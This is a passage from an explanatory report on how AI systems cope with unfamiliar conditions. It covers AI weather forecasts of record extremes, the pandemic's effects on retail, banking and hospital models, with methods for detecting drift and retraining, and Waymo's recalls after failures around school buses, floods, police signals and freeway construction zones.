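Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected similar trouble from probabilistic AI models, which produce many forecasts for the same day, because those models learn from the same archive. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

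### One forecast or many

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. The AI models in that study were trained to minimize squared error, so each forecasts the conditional mean, an average over the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

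Choosing cases by their outcome also creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If researchers score only the days when a record was broken, a forecaster who predicts a record every day looks excellent. An honest forecast of the average looks too low on those days, and by more when the record is broken by a wider margin. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found.

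Suppose, for example, that this morning's measurements make afternoon temperatures of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 degrees equally likely, and the local record is 39. The best forecast of the average is 40. On days that break the record, the temperature is 40, 41 or 42, so the forecast is 1 degree too low on average. It is 1.5 degrees too low on days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, and 2 degrees too low on days that beat it by 3. The errors grow just as they would if forecasts were capped at the old record, even though this forecast is above it.

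Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this problem out. They repeated the comparison using only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had smaller errors. They also counted false alarms and missed records, and HRES again did better.

The objection can explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but it can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that fell. If the record in the example were 41, a forecast of the average would never predict a new one, while a single simulation would predict one in a fifth of cases, which is how often new records would occur. With the record at 39, a simulation that picks one of the five temperatures at random is 1 degree too low on average on record days, the same as the forecast of the average. Its typical error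 (the root mean square) is larger, at 1.9 degrees against 1.3.

HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It might have contained more information about those days, or it might tend to forecast higher temperatures in general. The choice of data for checking the forecasts might also have favoured it. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, but a simulation picked at random from the ensemble would be warmer than the average only about half the time. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble, which may be part of the reason.

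Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts for the same day, called members. If 15 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 30%. The researchers tested two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared them with ECMWF's ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

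| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records that occurred per 100 forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 97 | 24% |

The ranges in the table cover different lead times, and the other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record is set and 0 if not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a record is set and 0.09 if not, and lower scores are better. Because the score includes days without a record, a forecaster can't improve it by always predicting records.

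An ensemble that predicts too many records can still do well on the share of records hotter than every member's forecast. This is partly why the corrected physics ensemble does as well as WeatherNext 2 on that measure, since only 72 records occur for every 100 it predicts. For the AI ensembles, the number is close to 100, which is a sign of good calibration, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

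During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, every member of the physics ensemble was still forecasting temperatures that were too low twelve hours before London passed the old record on 19 July. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022, using a coarser grid and adding cold and wind. They raised the threshold step by step above the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for heat were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two local standard deviations above it.

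Most of this gain came from days on which no such record fell, so it is weak evidence against a cap. The physics ensemble predicted about eight times as many of these extreme heat records as occurred, and it lost points for the false alarms. Only 28 cases exceeded the higher threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble. For cold, by contrast, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on the extreme records that fell. For wind, three of the four beat the physics ensemble when the threshold was the old record, though two of these lost their advantage at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

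### Two versions of the truth

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against ERA5 or the HRES analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. The two often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and measured each forecast against the dataset closest to it: ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES analysis for HRES. They also tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the same year using the coarser grid, changing only the data they measured errors against. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured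 against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the HRES analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset.

The new ensembles' scores also depend on which dataset they are measured against, because AI models learn the errors in their training data along with the weather. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis for their main results, and both AI ensembles had been tuned to it. When ERA5 was used instead, fewer records still exceeded every member of the AI ensembles than of the physics ensemble, but the AI ensembles had worse Brier scores for records three days ahead. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did well against ERA5 and badly against the HRES analysis.

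Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets draw on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and by 19% at three and a half days. But 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. These misses occur partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't reproduce every local peak.

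### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

The strongest winds of a tropical cyclone are harder to forecast than heat because they occupy a narrow ring, while heat spreads smoothly over large areas. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 cyclones, it compared ECMWF's ensemble with GenCast and with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2.

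FGN gave the storm's actual track more probability than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast did so in 78%. In the earlier years, an older version of GenCast had beaten the physics ensemble on 68% of storms. FGN also located the area of strongest wind better. However, both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis on average. ERA5, which the AI models were trained on, also underestimates tropical cyclone winds, so they may have learned part of this error from it.

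Good forecasts of a cyclone's path are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones got the paths right. Chalumeau and colleagues also chose storms that reached hurricane strength, whether or not they broke records, and the training data contained many hurricanes. The study therefore tests rare events rather than out-of-distribution ones. It includes only cases with a cyclone, so it can't measure how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

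AI models have also predicted the location of other storms well but not their strength. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models three to four days ahead, but missed the sharpness of the drop. The study's researchers speculate that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, relying on typical behaviour helped the models predict the timing, and may also explain why they missed how unusual the drop was.

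### Which findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible. A deterministic AI model can do worse than HRES on record heat while an AI ensemble does better than the physics ensemble, because the two comparisons use different AI forecasts and different physics-based models.

The studies directly conflict over whether probabilistic models have the same trouble with records as deterministic ones. For heat, the results from 2022 count against this expectation. AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble in both October studies, and the station data support this. The evidence for cold also favours AI ensembles, but it comes from one study. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still working on their own evaluation of probabilistic models. The original finding about deterministic models is solid for wind but uncertain for temperature, because the temperature ranking depends on which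 dataset is treated as the truth.

There is less disagreement about wind, and forecasting the strength of extreme winds is the best-supported weakness of current AI weather models. HRES was better at forecasting the strongest observed winds, whichever data were used. The advantage of some AI ensembles faded when winds exceeded the previous record, and the leading ensembles still made cyclones too weak.

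These results are consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because a local record and a deleted class of events are unfamiliar in different ways. When London passed 40 degrees in 2022, the temperature was new for London, but the archive contained many days above 40 degrees in other places, as well as many European heatwaves. A model trained on the whole globe can combine them. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones had no examples of them from any ocean. When the researchers put those from other oceans back into the training data, its forecasts improved considerably. Zhang and colleagues counted every value outside the local range as out-of-distribution, which covers both situations without distinguishing them.

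Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and they recommend more experiments with deleted events. None of these studies retrained a probabilistic forecasting model without its most extreme examples. The closest experiment is in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which describes StormGen, a program that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then had the program generate 32 versions of each, starting from its first rainfall. Many of these versions were longer and more intense than anything in the training data. But the developers had also told the program to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster would have to work out from the weather whether a storm will be extreme.

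## What happened to AI systems when the pandemic changed everyday behaviour?

The COVID-19 pandemic began abruptly in early 2020 and changed daily life for months, so a sudden event became a distribution shift. Record-breaking heat begins just as abruptly but usually passes within days, and forecasting models are then back in familiar conditions. The pandemic also affected many trained systems at once, because shops, banks and hospitals had all trained theirs on records of ordinary life.

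### Shops, advertisers and banks

Heaven reported in *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) that pandemic products filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in less than a week at the end of February, displacing phone cases, phone chargers and Lego.

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, sends workers called shoppers to collect orders from ordinary stores. The company can't see the shelves, so it uses a model to predict whether each item will be in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% after mid-March, as customers emptied stores of toilet paper, wipes and eggs. The engineers retrained the model on up to ten days of records instead of several weeks, adjusted its settings, and updated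 its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

Heaven also describes a company that supplies sauces and condiments to Indian retailers. Its inventory system failed when bulk orders came in. The training data contained no such spike in orders, and the company needed help to fix the system. This account comes from Pactera Edge, a consultancy that described automation as "in tailspin" and had a commercial interest in such problems.

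Featurespace, which detects credit card fraud, had much less trouble. People kept buying from Amazon and subscribing to Netflix, but they made fewer of the purchases that look suspicious, such as expensive items or payments in new places. Their behaviour changed a lot, but mostly towards the kinds of spending in the training data that the system handled best. Engineers only had to step in when many people began buying garden equipment and power tools.

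Phrasee, a London company whose software writes marketing emails and advertisements, changed the software's rules by hand because some of its sentences, though as fluent as before, had become tactless. Staff banned "going viral", references to discouraged activities such as "party wear", and phrases that might cause anxiety, such as "stock up". This was a form of concept drift, since the same phrases had been acceptable a month earlier.

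One company's repair could also cause problems for another. Amazon's warehouses were overloaded, and its search results seemed to favour sellers who made their own deliveries, the reverse of its usual practice. Sellers use automated bidding to decide how much to pay for advertisements. Nozzle, a consultancy that advises sellers, found that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked would buy. It began discussing with clients how to add delivery time to their bidding algorithms.

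At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, algorithms recommend items to human stylists, who decide what to send. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter. The recommendations were out of date, so the company relied more on its stylists to anticipate what customers wanted. The pandemic also introduced terms that Facebook's translation systems did not have, and Facebook's staff had to adapt the systems quickly.

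The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) gives a rough figure for how common these problems were. In a survey of 26 banks in August 2020, about 35% reported that the pandemic had made their models perform worse. The survey did not establish how much this mattered to the banks' business.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment matters. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

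In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and lined up the dates by the first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

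Part of that rise occurred because patients stayed away. With fewer patients, the share would have risen to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died.

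A model can therefore raise more alerts while working as well as ever. Suppose a model raises an alert for 60% of patients with sepsis and 6% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, it raises 30 correct alerts and 57 false ones. If the number with sepsis rises to 200, it raises 120 correct alerts and 48 false ones. The total number of alerts almost doubles, from 87 to 168, and the share that are correct rises from 34% to 71%.

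Now suppose that only 50 patients have sepsis, as before, but another 150 have COVID-19, with signs so similar that the model raises an alert for 60% of them too. The total is again 168 alerts (30 for sepsis, 90 for COVID-19 and 48 for other patients), but only 18% of them are correct. A hospital that only counted alerts couldn't tell this situation from the previous one.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michigan's experience as a harmful dataset shift, writing that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and caused "spurious alerting". Four months later, Wong and colleagues, who share an author with that letter, were more cautious. They had not measured the model's accuracy, and they presented a dataset shift only as a possible cause. They added that even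 correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched, and that hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit COVID-19. Michigan therefore had reason to pause the alerts without knowing how many were false.

The sepsis model also made errors before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites an evaluation at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. The evaluation used data from 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

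Too few alerts can be harder to notice than too many, because nurses complain when unnecessary alerts interrupt them. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) describes an algorithm that identifies the sickest cancer patients so that clinicians can ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. During the pandemic, it was 30% less likely to identify a patient who needed this conversation.

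Some hospital models kept working well during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on records from two German hospitals and found no significant loss of accuracy and no surge of alerts. At one hospital, the share of cases with a sepsis alert rose from 12% in 2018 to 17% in 2021, but the rise had started before the pandemic. At the other, it stayed near 13%. These yearly figures could hide a surge lasting a few weeks.

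### Detecting a lasting change in a stream of data

Michigan learned of the problem from its nurses, but software can also monitor the alert rate. A simple rule might raise an alarm whenever one week's rate exceeds 15%. A lower limit would cause false alarms in ordinary weeks, while this one would miss a rise to 12% that lasted all year. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small deviations over time. For each new value x, it calculates

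S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − target − allowance)

The target is the normal value, and the allowance is a margin for ordinary fluctuation. S starts at zero and grows while values are above the target plus the allowance. It shrinks when they fall below that level, but never goes below zero, so a long run of low values can't offset a later rise. When S passes a threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

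The weekly figures from Wong and colleagues show how the test works with a target of 9%, an allowance of 1 percentage point and a threshold of 5. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case and the week of the case itself, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10%, so S stayed at zero. The share was 11% the next week, which raised S to 11 − 9 − 1 = 1, and 15% the week after, which added 5 and brought S to 6. The test would have raised the alarm at the end of that week, 20 days after the first case and shortly before Michigan's pause. With the same settings, a steady rate of 12% would add 2 a week and set off the alarm in the third week.

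*Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection* (2025) emphasizes that the result depends on the settings. A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms, and nobody choosing settings in March 2020 knew how large the change would be. The test does need little memory, because it only has to store the last value of S. *Agile human activity recognition for wearable devices based on online incremental learning* (2026) uses a version for wearable devices, where memory is scarce. This version divides each deviation by the usual standard deviation, which puts different measurements on the same scale.

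Hospitals can run one CUSUM for increases and another for decreases, which would also catch missing alerts. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) tested such monitoring on commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays. It tracked how often each tool reported each finding and adjusted for patients' age and sex so that an older group of patients would not by itself cause an alarm. Age and sex capture only part of how sick patients are, so a change in the patients could still cause an alarm.

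### Labels that arrive late

Such an alarm shows that a model's inputs or outputs have changed. To find out whether its predictions have become worse, engineers need labels, the correct answers for recent cases. Instacart gets them quickly, because shoppers mark each item as found or not found while they collect the order. Hospitals often have to wait. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took their sepsis labels from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and these codes don't record when the sepsis began. If a patient stays for three weeks, the label comes three weeks after the first prediction. The first labels to arrive also over-represent patients with short stays.

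In the meantime, hospitals can monitor substitutes for accuracy, such as the distribution of predicted risks, as *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends. But a change in these substitutes doesn't always mean that the model has become less accurate. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A model checked the X-rays for 14 conditions. Its overall accuracy hardly changed during the first wave, but a test comparing recent images and outputs with earlier ones detected a shift. Kore and colleagues suggest using such detected shifts to decide when to pay for new labels and retest the model.

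Their test needed a lot of data. In one experiment they artificially increased the proportion of male patients. With 4,000 X-rays the test detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it never detected a change. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so the warning could come too late to act on. Overall accuracy can also stay high while the system gets worse at recognizing a single disease.

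### Old data or recent data?

When engineers retrain a model that has become worse, they have to decide how much old data to keep. Instacart's engineers described this as a choice between the volume of data and its freshness. Suppose a store used to have toilet paper on 95% of visits, panic buying cut this to 40% five days ago, and shoppers check the shelf four times a day. The average over the past 30 days is about 86%, far above the current rate. The average over ten days is about 68%, and over five days about 40%. But five days provide only 20 checks, so that estimate is typically off by 11 percentage points through chance alone, compared with 4.5 points for 120 checks at the new rate. The best choice depends on the size of the change and how quickly new data arrives.

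Training on recent data helps only if the data comes from after the change. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models to predict which surgical patients at a German university hospital would die in hospital. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May. The researchers tried giving older records less weight and training only on the last six months of 2019. Neither prevented the drop, which is unsurprising because no record from 2019 described a hospital in lockdown. The size of the drop is uncertain, since all the models were tested on the same 22 deaths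 in the second period.

For slower changes, recent data is more useful. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Models trained on data from 2017–2019 generally did better on patients from those years than models trained on all the earlier years, with exceptions for predicting death and the need for a ventilator. Training methods designed to find patterns that stay the same over time were not consistently better than ordinary training on the earlier years.

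In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) combined monitoring with retraining in a simulation based on records from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks, so labels took up to two weeks to arrive. A detector that needed no labels compared the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its earlier outputs. When it found a shift, the researchers updated the model. This worked better than updating on a fixed schedule or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The updates worked best with data from the previous 60 days, a period long enough to allow for late labels.

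Subasri and colleagues also found that longer training periods led to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had learned from older data as it adapts to new data. They say current rules don't clearly define which parts of a medical AI system its developers may change after authorization, which makes regulation another obstacle.

Some shifts need a smaller correction. A model may still rank patients correctly while giving all of them risks that are too low. Engineers can then recalibrate it by replacing its score s with a × s + b, with a and b chosen to fit recent cases. Adding 0.69 to every score, for instance, doubles the odds, so a risk of 10% becomes 18%. Fitting two numbers takes much less new data than retraining the whole model, and the ranking stays the same as long as a is positive. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues recommend considering recalibration when predicted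 risks no longer match what happens to patients, and retraining when the model's performance or clinical usefulness has deteriorated. Recalibration would not have helped with the second group of patients in the sepsis example, because the model could not distinguish COVID-19 from sepsis.

### When behaviour returns to normal

Fortune (April 2020) pointed out that life after lockdown would probably not resemble the data from before or during it. Each step back towards normal can therefore be another distribution shift for a model that has adapted to the pandemic. The detector that Kore and colleagues tested raised an alarm at the end of the first wave as well as at the start, with a delay.

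A model trained on a moving ten-day window will adapt again within about ten days of the change, but when Christmas shopping begins it will have no data from the previous December. A model trained on all the records has that data, but it may treat a few weeks of panic buying as normal for March. Engineers can also keep the version from before the pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals introducing a model in a new setting first run it without showing its output to clinicians. Engineers could test an old version the same way before using it again.

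Manual corrections need review too. Phrasee's ban on "party wear" made sense while people were avoiding parties, but someone has to remember to lift it, because a model can't learn that the ban is out of date while the rule keeps customers from seeing the phrase.

Instacart chose corrections that are easy to reverse. In a later account, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, the company explains that its models adapt slowly to abrupt changes because they need many new observations. The website offers an item only if its predicted probability of being in stock is above a threshold. While the models catch up, staff can change that threshold. If they raise it from 60% to 80%, for example, customers see fewer products, but shoppers find more of what customers order. Staff can set different thresholds for particular retailers, places and types of product, and later lower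 them without retraining the models. The company still needed such adjustments after the grocery market had stabilized, because floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula caused similar problems on a smaller scale. A new threshold helps only if the outdated model still gives higher probabilities to the items that are more likely to be on the shelf.

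## What goes wrong when driverless cars meet unusual road situations?

The pandemic changed conditions for months, whereas a driverless car usually works in fairly stable conditions that a closed lane or a police officer may interrupt for a few minutes. Most of the public evidence on how driverless cars perform during these interruptions comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas and is the only US operator that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for researchers to calculate a crash rate.

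### The record on ordinary streets

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

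Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because the two groups report different kinds of crashes. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scrape on the way into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers read the companies' reports and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which covered several companies. This judgement is subjective, but they also counted the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash count.

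Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that figure is based on two crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which helps explain why so few people were hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show that the cars drive as well as an alert person.

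Waymo reports that over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. The first figure implies 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

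Both comparisons leave out freeways and count only crashes, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to the mileage but not to the crash count.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires cars in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on an undivided two-lane road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The next month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation. By December the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymos. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

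Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month. When one company owns the whole fleet, a recall means formally reporting a defect and providing a remedy, usually a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

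Rarity doesn't explain this failure well, because school buses stop many times every school day and the cars had responded to them before. The rule about priority vehicles existed before the August release, but it caused this kind of trouble only after the new predictions began to trigger it at the wrong moment.

Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November, but on 19 December a camera on an Austin bus recorded a Waymo moving through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross, Education Week (2026) reports. The company also spent four hours testing two cars around seven school buses, but an official who helped told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a January 2026 case in which the car stopped and drove on only after a remote assistance agent wrongly told it that the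 bus had no active signals.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came afterward. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

School transport officials estimate from surveys that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year in the US. Austin recorded thousands of violations in one school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. In the January case, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo. But human drivers vastly outnumber robotaxis, so we can't tell from these totals which are worse. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

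### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Someone had already pulled another empty Waymo out of high water on 4 April, Traffic Technology Today reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Rarity is a more plausible explanation here, since deep water on a fast road is uncommon. But the car detected the water and responded wrongly. Slowing down without stopping is reasonable for a large puddle but dangerous when the water can carry a car away. More examples of floods would help only if the system learned from them to distinguish the two, or if engineers made it stop when it couldn't tell.

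Waymo first restricted where its cars could drive, without changing how they drove. From 20 April it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to operate. The restrictions relied on predicting where flooding would occur, and in May the company had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

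### Police directing traffic

On 8 May 2026 (the date given in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*), a Waymo approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. It stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the road directly ahead was clear, the car set off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the ones blocking its view. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that this is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault.

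The software recognized the officer's signal to stop but stopped applying the instruction when a passing lorry hid the officer from view. A human driver knows that the order stands until the officer changes it.

Hand signals and crossing traffic are not rare, but the combination is less common. A system can handle each one correctly and still go wrong when they occur together if nothing in its rules or training connects them. Schank's story of the would-be supervisor who buys arsenic similarly puts familiar parts in an unfamiliar sequence. Hand signals matter most when the usual rules have stopped working, for example when a power cut has turned off the traffic lights.

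Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November and on 19 November filed a recall covering all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that its cars had already driven on California freeways for years.

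The first known cases of Waymo's cars entering construction zones happened in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. Elliot Slade, a passenger caught in a construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

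Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. Its original filing to NHTSA, on 17 June, covered 3,871 vehicles and described the remedy only in general terms. The 2 July version described new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. At the end of July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return.

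Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

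Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving that day, but on 9 November three more cars entered closed lanes. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

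Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, though it still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 19 November it filed another recall, this time for all 4,488 vehicles. By the end of the month Waymo still had no permanent remedy, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

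Road works are an ordinary part of freeway driving, but Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and attributed the latest recall to unusual circumstances. In its filing on the incidents in May, Waymo did not mention rarity. It wrote that the system had wrongly prioritized other hazards over the construction zone, had failed to recognize the zone, or both. That explanation doesn't establish how much each cause contributed, and the two need different remedies.

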